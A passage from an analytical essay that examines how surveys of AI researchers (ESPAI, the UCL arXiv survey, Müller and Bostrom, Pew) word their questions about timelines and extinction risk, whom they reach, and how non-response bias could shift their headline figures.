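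The order of the questions is another possible explanation. Before the organisers ask about FAOL, they ask when machines could fully automate the work of truck drivers, retail salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers. They then ask each respondent to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and to say when that would happen. Someone who has just answered 2110 for that occupation can't consistently give an earlier date for all occupations. The organisers don't ask these questions before the HLMI question. In 2023 respondents most often named computer and mathematical occupations, followed by scientific ones, so many had just been thinking about how hard it would be to automate work close to their own. Asking half of the group the FAOL question first would show how much the order matters.

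The 2016 results suggest that naming a last occupation does not fully explain why people give later dates for jobs. That year, respondents who had studied in North America put HLMI 74 years away and the automation of AI researchers' jobs 124 years away. For those who had studied in Asia, the figures were 30 and 109. It makes little sense for a single occupation to take decades longer to automate than every task, and the question about AI researchers doesn't ask anyone to imagine the hardest job. Only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016, so the regional figures for jobs are rough, but they fit the idea that people give later dates whenever they have a job in mind.

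The instructions also differ. Respondents to the HLMI question must assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL question has no such sentence, so its respondents may allow for a world war or an economic collapse. If they saw a 20% chance of a disruption that stopped AI progress for good, their FAOL curve would reach 50% only when the probability of FAOL without disruption reached 62.5%. This would make the FAOL date later, though probably by much less than 69 years. Organisers could measure the delay by adding the sentence for a random half of the FAOL group.

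The name "full automation of labor" may also mislead respondents, because it sounds like a world in which workers have lost their jobs. Laws or customers' preferences could delay that long after the technology was ready. The definition covers only feasibility, but some respondents may still forecast adoption. Keeping the definition and changing the name would test this.

The choice of question also affects how much opinion appears to have changed. Between 2022 and 2023, the FAOL date moved by 48 years and the HLMI date by 13. Until someone runs the tests above, there is little reason to treat either date as the researchers' real view.

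### Three versions of the extinction question

The three versions of the extinction question differ in meaning as well as wording. Where the general version has "future AI advances", the loss-of-control version has "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third version adds "within the next 100 years" to the general one. The 2023 answers were:

| Version | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
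|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Some of these differences are logically consistent. Any extinction within 100 years also counts as extinction at some time, so the 100-year version should get an equal or lower probability than the general one. The answers fit this, since fewer people gave 10% or more to the 100-year version. The equal medians are also consistent, because a respondent may think that if AI ever causes such a disaster, it will do so within 100 years.

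The higher median for loss of control is inconsistent, because that version covers only one way AI advances could destroy humanity. But the inconsistency is smaller than it looks from the medians. The shares of respondents giving at least 10% differ by only four percentage points, and with samples of this size, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in roughly one comparison in ten. One median is twice the other mainly because one share is just under half and the other just over. The 2022 medians were in the same order, which makes chance a less convincing explanation, although fewer than 170 people answered each version that year.

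The gap between the loss-of-control version and the 100-year version is wider, at ten percentage points. These answers can still be consistent, because neither event includes the other. Humans might lose control of AI in 300 years, or a virus designed with AI might kill everyone in 2060 while people still controlled AI.

AI Impacts argues from the three versions that the median researcher puts the general risk at 5% or more. Every version had a median of at least 5%, and the general risk can't be smaller than the risk within a century or from one cause. The argument assumes that respondents would follow this logic, which the loss-of-control answers make somewhat doubtful. But the conclusion holds without that assumption, since the largest group answered the general question directly and had a median of 5%.

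### Percentages and "1 in X"

In all three ESPAI versions, respondents give a probability on a scale from 0 to 100. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute reported a test which suggests that this format itself may produce answers such as 5%. The participants were college graduates from the general public, not AI researchers or practised forecasters. When the institute asked them for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it first showed them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million.

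The first median, 5%, is 750,000 times the second, 1 in 15 million. Grace and colleagues say the test was about existential risk from AI, but the two medians people usually quote are for human extinction by 2100.

The second format changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so the two medians can't show which change mattered more. An experiment with four groups could separate the two effects by using each answer form with and without the examples.

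It is also unclear which answer to believe. Someone who accepts the lightning figure and says 1 in 15 million is claiming that human extinction is 50 times less likely than being killed by lightning. If the same person says 5%, they are claiming it is 15,000 times more likely. Many of the graduates had probably never formed an opinion on the matter, and each format suggested a scale. The percentage format draws attention to whole numbers between 0 and 100, while the lightning example draws attention to odds in the hundreds of thousands.

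Grace gives several reasons to doubt that this undermines the ESPAI results. One is that someone with a tiny probability in mind would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is correct, but it assumes that respondents have a definite number in mind before they see the question. If the question's format helps to create the number, a person can sincerely answer 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in the other without rounding.

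She also points out that many researchers answered 10% or 50%. AI Impacts finds it hard to believe that these were confused attempts to express tiny probabilities. This is a good argument against the idea that "5%" is a polite way of saying "almost never", but a weaker one against the possibility that a percentage scale raises everyone's answers, because the scale would then inflate the high answers too.

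Her third argument is that if examples of rare events lowered estimates permanently, people who had thought about AI risk at length should give lower figures, because they would already have met such examples. In 2023, however, the median for extinction or disempowerment was 9% among respondents who had thought about the subject "a lot" or "a great deal", and 5% among those who had thought about it little or very little. This counts against the idea that the 5% would disappear on reflection, but it isn't conclusive, because people who are already worried are more likely to spend time on the subject, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge about a similar result in the same survey.

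Grace also notes, fairly, that to her knowledge researchers have observed the effect only once, and that even a confirmed effect would not show that the smaller numbers are more accurate. She and her colleagues suggest that AI researchers' quantitative training may also protect them from it. The protection is evidently incomplete, since the fixed-years wording doubles their estimated time to HLMI, but a factor of two is far smaller than a factor of 750,000. A future ESPAI could test this by giving the "1 in X" format to a random part of its sample. If the researchers' median stayed near 5%, the objection would be much weaker. If it fell to one in a million, the 5% figure could no longer be used to measure how large researchers think the risk is, though comparisons between rounds that use the same format might still be informative.

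### Objections to what the questions ask

Other critics object more to the subject of the questions than to their format. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take part in the 2023 survey but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he says that many of them are written from the perspective of people who expect AI to cause doom. Some require respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every AI researcher accepts. He thinks that almost any answer to those questions could support alarming conclusions.

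The objection about HLMI applies to some questions, such as the one about five long-run outcomes, which requires respondents to assume that HLMI will exist. It does not apply to the best-known question, about extinction, because all three versions mention only future AI advances or systems. Respondents can also answer that HLMI will never arrive in the fixed-probabilities version of the question about dates.

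An assumption of this kind is legitimate as long as reports of the result include it. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that HLMI will ever exist, and a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it does. Because the question tells her to assume that HLMI will exist, she should answer 10%, but her overall probability of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI is 4%. A newspaper that reported 10% as her overall probability would overstate it by a factor of 2.5.

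Dietterich's claim that almost any answer could support alarm goes too far. If nearly everyone had entered 0%, the survey would have been strong evidence that researchers were not worried. His complaint that the survey concentrates on how much to worry is stronger. People who would never have raised extinction themselves still give a number when asked about it, and an open question about their concerns would better show how many would raise it. However, the 2023 survey also covered other harms, and according to AI Impacts, half of the respondents answered questions about dangers such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction.

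Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it encourages speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism, and leaves unclear what the imagined AI could do and when. He also thinks such vague ideas distract from more urgent problems that already exist.

Van Erven is right that none of the versions describes how a disaster would unfold, although one extinction version names a broad cause and another sets a time limit. Two researchers who both enter 10% may be thinking of different events, and a government could not tell from their answers whether to spend money on laboratory security or on controlling AI systems. Naming the cause did not lower the estimates, so a more detailed question would not necessarily produce less alarming answers.

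Some researchers also suspect that funding influenced the choice of questions. Part of AI Impacts' money has come from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and has increasingly focused on dangers from AI. Grace replies that she has written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that her colleagues' views vary more than people think. AI Impacts adds that it has little reason to please anyone, because funding for this kind of work has been easy to find. These replies don't prove that the questions are neutral, but the organisers have published the full questionnaire, so critics can judge the wording without guessing at motives.

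Grace's main answer to Dietterich and van Erven is that people need to know whether most AI researchers regard existential risk as a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. This justifies asking about extinction, but it doesn't make the percentage a risk assessment. Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyse the risk carefully, notes that the survey does not ask them to support their predictions, and wants funding for research that assesses each risk and benefit. Grace takes a similar position in AI Impacts' account of its methods, where she writes that the forecasts are rough estimates and that more dedicated analysis is often a better response to them than acting on the exact numbers.

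## Who is invited and who answers

However well its questions are worded, a survey shows only what the people who answered it think. Readers can usually check how the organisers chose whom to invite and who was left out. The effect of non-response is much harder to measure, because nobody knows the views of the people who didn't reply.

### Whom the lists leave out

AI Impacts builds the ESPAI invitation list from people who published papers at six venues in the year before the survey. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Selecting people by venue leaves the organisers little room to favour those they agree with, but it excludes anyone who published only elsewhere, or not at all, that year.

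The most obvious gap is staff at frontier AI companies, who now publish less at these venues. Their views may well differ from those of other researchers. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, for example, academics were more doubtful than company researchers about explosive growth. If that split holds more widely, an invitation list with too few company researchers will tend to produce later forecast dates. In the 2023 round, respondents in industry and academia gave the same median probability of extinction or disempowerment, 5%. This is weak evidence about staff at frontier companies, because "industry" covers anyone employed by a firm, and most firms don't train frontier models.

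Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the organisers in Scientific American for still leaving out the leading conferences on AI and ethics, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society). Adding four venues in 2023 hardly changed the ESPAI results, but those four publish mostly technical work, so adding ethics conferences could still change them. The omission is defensible if the survey is meant to describe people who build AI systems, but if it is meant to describe "AI experts" in general, it leaves out many of the people who study how those systems affect the public.

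*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey run from University College London (UCL) that used a much wider list. The researchers took 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 on arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. The papers came from four categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language. The team identified 165,226 authors and emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random.

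This list includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. When asked how much their job involved AI, 75% of respondents said "mostly", 20% said "somewhat", and most of the rest said "slightly". The UCL team chose arXiv partly because researchers in firms and the public sector use it, but 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. This list, too, omits researchers at frontier companies who post nothing publicly.

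The UCL questionnaire was available only in English. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that everyone on their list had published in English, so the questionnaire's language probably excluded fewer people than the choice of archive did. Researchers who publish only in Chinese were not on the list. Of the respondents who named the country they worked in, 8% named China and 11% the United Kingdom. The questionnaire's language may have contributed to these shares, but so may the choice of archive or differences in willingness to answer a British university's survey.

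### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom did not use a single list. In 2012 and 2013 they put the same questions to four groups of experts with different outlooks:

| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
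| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | About 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 18% |

The last column assumes that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, under Müller and Bostrom's looser definition.

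People at the philosophy conference mostly did theoretical work and were often critical of claims that AI would progress easily. People at the AGI conferences believed the field should return to building general intelligence. The Greek association accepts only published AI researchers. The most-cited authors were mostly senior technical researchers, many of them American.

Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the first two groups' conferences, so those people knew who was asking and replied far more often. As a result, people from the AGI conferences made up 20% of those invited but 42% of those who answered. The median date for all respondents is 2040, the same as for the AGI group, although the medians for the other three groups were 2048 or 2050. The overall mean of 18% for catastrophe would fall to about 12% if each group were weighted by the number of people invited.

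Interest in the subject seems to explain the gap in the last column better than Müller and Bostrom's distinction between "theoretical" and "technical" groups. Their distinction is odd because they also report that the vast majority of the AGI participants did technical work. The two groups with high estimates had chosen to attend conferences about the nature or future of AI, while the other two had joined a professional body or been cited often.

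### One survey, several response rates

A response rate is one number divided by another, and organisers have some choice over both. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for American pollsters, defines six standard versions. They differ in whether partly completed questionnaires count as responses, and in how organisers treat people who may not have been eligible at all:

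| People whose eligibility is unknown | Only completed questionnaires count | Partly completed ones count too |
|---|---|---|
| All stay in the denominator | RR1 | RR2 |
| An estimated share stays | RR3 | RR4 |
| None stays | RR5 | RR6 |

Of the six response rates, RR1 is the lowest and RR6 the highest. In an email survey, an invitee's eligibility is often unknown because the message bounced or may have reached an abandoned address.

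The next table shows how much the choice of numerator matters. It divides every count by the number of addresses emailed:

| Survey | What counts as a response | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCL, 2024 | Started | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| | Completed | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| | Analysed | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| ESPAI, 2023 | Opened | 3,270 | 16.3% |
| | Answered at least one question | 2,778 | 13.8% |
| | Finished | 2,650 | 13.2% |
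| ESPAI, 2024 | Answered | 2,052 | 10.3% |
| | Analysed | 1,580 | 8.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which they label RR6. This rate counts everyone who started the survey as at least a partial response. Under AAPOR's rules, people who leave almost at once are non-respondents, so the rate should be lower if many of the 2,277 people who started but didn't finish answered very little. The analysis covers only completed questionnaires from people who consented, so the most relevant rate for readers of the results is 4.3%.

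The published response rate for ESPAI in 2023 is 15%, because Grace and colleagues left out 1,607 addresses that bounced or failed. AI Impacts compares this with 4% for the UCL survey, but the two rates measure different things. The 15% is the share of working addresses from which someone answered at least one question, while the 4% is analysed questionnaires as a share of all addresses. Using completed questionnaires and all addresses for both, the rates are 13.2% and 5.3%, so ESPAI's rate was about two and a half times UCL's, not nearly four times. ESPAI respondents received $50, and UCL respondents received nothing. In 2023 Grace and colleagues offered the $50 to one of two pilot groups, and that group replied so much more often that they extended the offer to everyone.

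AI Impacts also criticises the UCL team for excluding about 20% of their completed questionnaires. ESPAI's own organisers removed 472 of 2,052 answers (23%) in the 2024 round, though they had a clear reason, having invited those people by mistake. The removal makes the response rate uncertain. Portfolio gives a rate of 10%, counting both the mistaken invitations and the answers to them. Dividing the 1,580 remaining answers by all 19,874 invitations gives 8%, which is too low because the total still includes the mistaken invitations. If people invited by mistake replied about as often as everyone else, the rate among the intended recipients was also about 10%.

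These rates are ordinary for large surveys, but a survey with an ordinary response rate can still have a large error. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and the expected rate was about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

### How wrong the result could be

Suppose organisers invite 1,000 researchers and 100 reply, of whom 51 give at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar disaster. These are roughly the proportions for ESPAI in 2024. The organisers know nothing about the views of the other 900. If none of them hold that view, the true share is 51 in 1,000, or about 5%. If all of them do, it is 951 in 1,000, or about 95%. The organisers can't narrow this range without some assumption about the people who didn't reply.

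Neither extreme is believable, so it is more useful to ask how strongly concern affects the decision to reply. Suppose concerned researchers are twice as likely to reply as the rest. If 342 of the 1,000 invitees are concerned and 15% of them reply, that gives 51 replies. If 7.4% of the other 658 reply, that gives 49. So about 34% of invitees would be concerned, compared with 51% of respondents.

More generally, if a share *s* of respondents is concerned, and concerned people are *k* times as likely to reply, the true share is *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)). For *s* = 51%, this gives:

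| How likely concerned people are to reply, compared with others | True share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 68% |
| Equally likely | 51% |
| One and a half times | 41% |
| Twice | 34% |
| Three times | 26% |

The first row covers the possibility that the bias runs in the other direction. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Some of these researchers, though not necessarily all, are unconcerned about its dangers.

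Some evidence about which rows are plausible comes from 2023, when Grace and colleagues used public sources to look up the gender, region, seniority and type of employer of random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. The largest difference was in type of employer, with people in industry 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. If concern had an effect of that size in 2024, the true share would be about 39%. A factor of two would be larger than any difference they measured, but opinions about AI could easily affect willingness to answer a survey about AI more than type of employer does.

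A smaller bias than this would change the well-known 5% median. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If researchers who would give 5% or more were about 1.4 times as likely to reply as the rest, their true share would be just under half, and the true median would fall below 5%. The median might still be 2% or 3%, so this would not show that most researchers consider the risk negligible.

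### AI Impacts' evidence against a large bias

Katja Grace thinks a bias of this kind is unlikely to be large, and gives several reasons in AI Impacts' FAQ. She wrote it in 2025 about the 2023 round, so she is defending the median of 5%, not the 10% from 2024.

Her first argument is that hardly anyone dropped out. In 2023, 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end. Even if the missing 5% were the least concerned people in the survey, and the least concerned 5% of the rest then skipped the second question on extinction, both medians would still be 5%. So large numbers of unconcerned researchers can't have started the questionnaire, disliked its questions and left.

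The argument is weaker for 2022, when only 73% finished. It also doesn't cover the 492 people who opened the 2023 questionnaire and answered nothing. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction, so most probably left for other reasons. But in the extreme case where all 492 would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, the share putting it at 5% or more would fall from 58% to 49%.

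The 10% median from 2024 has even less room for error. Of the 1,580 respondents, 91 gave no answer on extinction. If all 91 had given less than 10%, the share giving at least 10% would have been 48%, not 51%.

Grace also points to the vague invitation, which gave most recipients no reason to expect a question about extinction. Some could have guessed, because the emails named the organisers and linked to earlier rounds, which the press had covered widely, but she doubts that many did. In 2016, when almost nobody had heard of AI Impacts, the survey had a higher response rate and the same 5% median for an extremely bad outcome.

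Leaving risk out of a survey invitation doesn't prevent a skewed sample if people who care more about the future of AI in general are more likely to answer. Vox's *Thousands of AI experts are torn about what they've created* suggests that the researchers most optimistic about AI may not have bothered to answer in 2016, which a vague invitation would not have prevented.

In 2022 Grace sent some invitations under different affiliations and logos, including those of Oxford University, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its concern about extinction. Before reminders, every combination of logos had a response rate of 8% or 9%. She calls this "not a careful scientific experiment", because she was trying to raise the response rate and changed other parts of the email at the same time. The similar rates are fair evidence that no logo attracted or repelled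 a great many people. But she compared response rates rather than answers, and a safety group's logo could attract 20 worried researchers and put off 20 sceptics without changing the rate.

The best evidence comes from people with little interest in the subject. Grace looked separately at respondents who had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, meaning it had come up in conversation a few times at most. The median estimate for extinction or disempowerment among these roughly 620 people was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who had barely thought about a topic are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on a survey because of strong views on it, so the 5% median can't be due to committed campaigners.

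This doesn't show that the 620 are typical of uninterested researchers. A researcher who has thought little about superhuman machines because the idea seems silly may be more likely to delete the email than one who never got round to thinking about them. The check also covers only the median, and interest might affect how many people give high figures. The paper's appendix doesn't settle this, because two of its tables conflict. In one, 71% of people who had thought about the subject a lot or a great deal gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of more than 10%, against 34% of those who had thought about it little. In the other, the median for people who had thought more is 5%, which is impossible if 71% of them gave more than 10%.

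The survey under-represents women, whose share of respondents was about 66% of their share of non-respondents. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. But only about one in ten researchers on the list was a woman, so the overall results would have changed very little if women had responded at the same rate as men.

People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI sooner and gave a median probability of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those educated in Europe and North America. Equal response rates would therefore make researchers look more worried. They would also raise the share of respondents with a known region who had studied in Asia from 39% to about 46%, which would bring the HLMI date forward by less than a year.

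Mitchell ignored her invitation because she doesn't respond to strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that junior people are more likely to answer, and she is right, since authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. In the 2019 survey by Horowitz and his co-authors, respondents had also published less influential work than non-respondents, and they were more likely to be academics. In ESPAI, though, citations made little difference to opinions about risk. Of respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents. The figure was lower, at 48%, among those who had spent 20 years or more in their field.

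Comparisons like these can reveal a bias only if it follows a characteristic that the organisers can look up, so they can't show whether, among women in Asia or senior academics in Europe, the people more worried about AI were more likely to answer. Grace accepts that nonresponse bias is hard to eliminate, and suggests offering some people much more than $50 to see whether the extra respondents give different answers. That would be a better test than any of the checks so far, because it would recruit some of the people who would normally not answer.

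### People who refuse, and who pays

Some experts refuse to answer surveys because of their opinions, as Thomas Dietterich did in 2023. More than ten years earlier, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom. He told them that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided and that their questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". Neither man's view counts towards the survey medians, and a survey's dropout figures don't include people who never answer a question.

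Müller and Bostrom tried to find out what non-respondents thought. They picked 28 at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three replied. Compared with their own group's median, the two from the most-cited group expected high-level machine intelligence earlier, and the one from the philosophy conference expected it 55 years later. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected a later date, but three answers were too few to provide much. The other 25 had by then ignored or refused several requests, and the firmest sceptics are probably among them.

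In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to quickly explain why they had not taken part. Only 12 people used it. Two of them said that one reason was to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as attention to long-term risks at the expense of existing problems. Grace thinks such refusals could account for at most about 10% of non-respondents, and that even this would have a small effect.

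Her estimate of the effect is reasonable for the 2023 result. Suppose that a tenth of that year's non-respondents refused because of their opinions and would all have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, while the other non-respondents resembled the people who answered. The share giving 5% or more would then fall from 58% to 53%, and the median would still be at least 5%. Under the same assumptions, the 2024 share giving at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment would fall from 51% to about 46%, which would bring that median below 10%.

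Some critics suspect that the survey's funding shapes the questions, and it could affect the sample too. Open Philanthropy, which promotes effective altruism, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2022 and 2023 rounds. O'Donovan and colleagues also point out that an organisation focused on existential risk runs the series.

Grace replies that much of the money goes to respondents, to reduce nonresponse bias. She argues that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing that bias and then feel obliged to the funder to put it back. This is a good answer to the charge that the organisers want a slanted sample. Grace and colleagues also preregistered their analysis plan for the 2023 round and published the anonymised data, so critics can check whether they chose their statistics to suit a funder. None of this affects invitees who recognise the organisers and refuse because of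 who funds them, and the number of such invitees is unknown.

### Changed minds or changed samples

When the HLMI date moves between two rounds, either researchers have changed their minds or different researchers have answered. Asking the same people twice would separate the two explanations. Horowitz and his co-authors tried this in 2019 by writing to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 ESPAI round. Of these, 84 replied, and the team could match 49 people's answers with their earlier ones.

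The 49 people who answered the same question in both 2016 and 2019 first gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance by 2062, then by 2076. If anything, they had become more cautious, though with so few people the change could easily be chance. Over the same period, the date from separate samples hardly moved, from 2058 to 2060 when the team analysed both surveys the same way. Individual forecasts can therefore change even when the average is stable.

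AI Impacts invited 1,634 people in 2016, and only 49 of them (3%) both answered then and gave usable answers again in 2019. People who had studied in Asia, who usually expect HLMI sooner, were less likely to reply the second time. That may make the group's dates later than average in both years, but it doesn't explain why the same people gave later dates in 2019 than in 2016.

The 2022 and 2023 surveys used separate samples, but most of the 13-year move in the HLMI date between them probably reflects changed minds. The four added venues did not cause the move, because 2023 respondents who had published at the two original venues and those who had not gave dates only about three months apart. An influx of newcomers to AI research is also unlikely to explain it, because time in the field had no significant effect on respondents' dates. The response rate was similar too, at 17% in 2022 and 15%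 in 2023. However, the publicity around ChatGPT could have changed which researchers chose to answer.

The rise in risk estimates between 2023 and 2024 is less certain. Both surveys drew on the same venues, but the response rate fell from 13.8% of emails to 10.3%. Across the three versions of the extinction question, the share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10% rose only from about 47% to 51%. If concerned researchers were about a fifth more likely than others to reply in 2024, and no more likely in 2023, that would explain the rise even if nobody had changed their mind. The organisers could test this by comparing the answers of people who responded in both years, if they can identify them.

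## Surveys of researchers' attitudes and worries

Some social scientists think surveys should not ask AI researchers for dates and probabilities. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) argue that such questions treat researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, when the evidence about a new technology's risks is usually uncertain. They say that ESPAI's extinction question reveals very little about how uncertain AI researchers are or how much their views differ, and does not accommodate people who think about risk in other ways. They define risks broadly, as possible threats to things people value, including health, livelihoods and democracy. They would rather ask researchers what worries them about their own field, how fast AI should advance and who should be responsible for its effects.

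Katja Grace defends forecasts by arguing that every policy on AI already relies on a guess about its effects, which is also a reply to the UCL team. A government can't learn from a list of worries whether a danger is likely enough to justify an expensive precaution. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace concedes part of the criticism, writing that experts' predictions vary so widely that most must be fairly inaccurate, though their combined judgement might still be good.

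The criticism that probabilities hide disagreement applies more to the median than to the survey question, because ESPAI's published answers show the full range. The UCL team has a stronger case about other ways of thinking about risk. ESPAI asks about eleven kinds of harm, but its organisers chose them, and an open question lets researchers raise concerns that the organisers didn't list.

### Benefits, harms and the public

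The UCL team ran its survey in June and July 2024. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation published a first report on the answers, *Visions, values, voices*, in March 2025, and the paper by O'Donovan and colleagues followed a year later. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* points out that the survey predates reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

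Of the 4,260 respondents, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. Tech Brew splits the 87% into 54% who saw more benefits and 33% who saw a rough balance. The 33% can be added to either side, so a writer could just as accurately report that 42% of researchers thought the risks were at least as great as the benefits.

The British public was less positive. In a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics, 57% thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, and 28% thought the risks were greater. Among the public, 36% did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers. The UCL sample came from 92 countries, so the comparison is rough, though the team found no substantial differences between its British respondents and the rest.

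Researchers and the public agreed much more about harms. Both groups most often selected disinformation (77% of researchers), use of personal data without consent (65%) and cybercrime (59%). Researchers' fourth most common choice was reduced social interaction, while the public's was worse customer service.

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar pattern in the United States. Pew surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024 and also questioned 1,013 AI experts. Among the experts, 76% expected AI to benefit them personally and 15% expected it to harm them. Among the public, 24% expected benefit and 43% expected harm. Asked about how people do their jobs, 73% of experts and 23% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect over the next 20 years.

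The gap on personal benefit probably exists partly because the experts work on AI and can expect to gain from its growth. Both groups worried that regulation would fall short, so the experts' optimism doesn't imply that they oppose regulation. Few people in either group thought AI would be good for news or elections.

### The one thing that worries them most

The UCL team also asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer. To count free-text answers, researchers code them, which means reading each one and giving it one or more labels. The team first tried topic-modelling software, which groups texts automatically, but found it unhelpful. One researcher then sorted a tenth of the answers by hand and came up with 65 labels. After discussion the team settled on 51, including labels for answers that were irrelevant or fitted nowhere else,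 and gave each answer up to three. These are some of the results:

| Label | What it covers | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional harm by criminals or members of the public | 10.6% |
| Misuse | Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading content | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | Replacement of workers | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | Whether AI follows human values and stays under human control | 4.0% |
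| Existential risk | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | Development of superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Safety | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe | 1.6% |
| Nothing | No concern | 1.4% |
| Disempowerment | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation | 1.0% |

The label shares add up to about 137%, so many answers had more than one label, even though the question asked for one thing. About 126 answers were labelled "existential risk", and some of those may also have mentioned other worries.

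"Alignment and control" is labelled separately from existential risk, although loss of control is one of the main ways people expect AI to cause a catastrophe. If no answer had both labels, merging them would give 7.4% and move existential risk from sixteenth place to fourth, just above jobs. Adding "disempowerment", "advanced AI" and "safety" would bring the total to at most 12%. That figure would overstate the share who most fear an AI catastrophe, because some of these answers concern present-day systems or are too vague to classify. The true share is probably above 3% but still small.

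Similarly, Ananya Karanam, the survey's primary coder, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about control or alignment. She also acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

The team's own examples show how hard the answers were to code. The sample answer for "misuse" describes AI as a powerful tool that "can be misused in the wrong hands", which could equally describe malicious use. A researcher's fear that terrorists will use AI to design a virus could be coded under "malicious use" even if she expects the virus to kill everyone. The paper does not report how often two people independently coding the same answers would agree.

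### A top worry and a probability

In December 2024, five months after the UCL survey closed, 51% of ESPAI respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. This is compatible with the UCL result because UCL respondents had to pick one worry, so a worry that everyone ranked second would score zero. ESPAI respondents estimated the size of one risk without comparing it with others.

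A sixty-year-old woman whose doctor asks what worries her most about her health might say her knees, which hurt every day. Asked next how likely she thinks she is to die of cancer, she might say 20%. Her answers are consistent, and it would be wrong to conclude from the first that she thinks cancer is unlikely.

The two results are still a little surprising together. If both held for the same 100 researchers, 51 would give extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, but only three would name existential risk as their main worry, so at least 48 of the 51 would name something else. Yet a 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million deaths on average, far more than anyone expects from deepfakes or fraud. A researcher who ranked her worries by expected deaths would put extinction first.

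There are several possible reasons why most researchers don't name extinction as a worry. They may give more weight to harms that are already happening or that they can do something about. They may have had disempowerment in mind when they answered ESPAI, and regard it as less terrible than extinction. Extinction may not occur to them until a survey mentions it. Or they may have given the 10% figure only because they were asked for a number, without really believing it.

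Some of the difference may also come from the samples, since the UCL team invited a wider range of researchers. But this can't explain all of it, because ESPAI's respondents were also far more likely to worry about false information than about a powerful AI system with badly set goals.

A single questionnaire, sent to a random sample from one list, could test these explanations. Half of the respondents would write down their greatest worry and then estimate the chance of extinction and, separately, of permanent disempowerment. The other half would make the estimates first. Everyone would estimate the chance of the harm they had named, over the same period. Finally, anyone who gave extinction at least a 10% chance but named another worry would say why, choosing from reasons such as "it is too far away", "I can't do anything about it" and "I have little confidence in my number".

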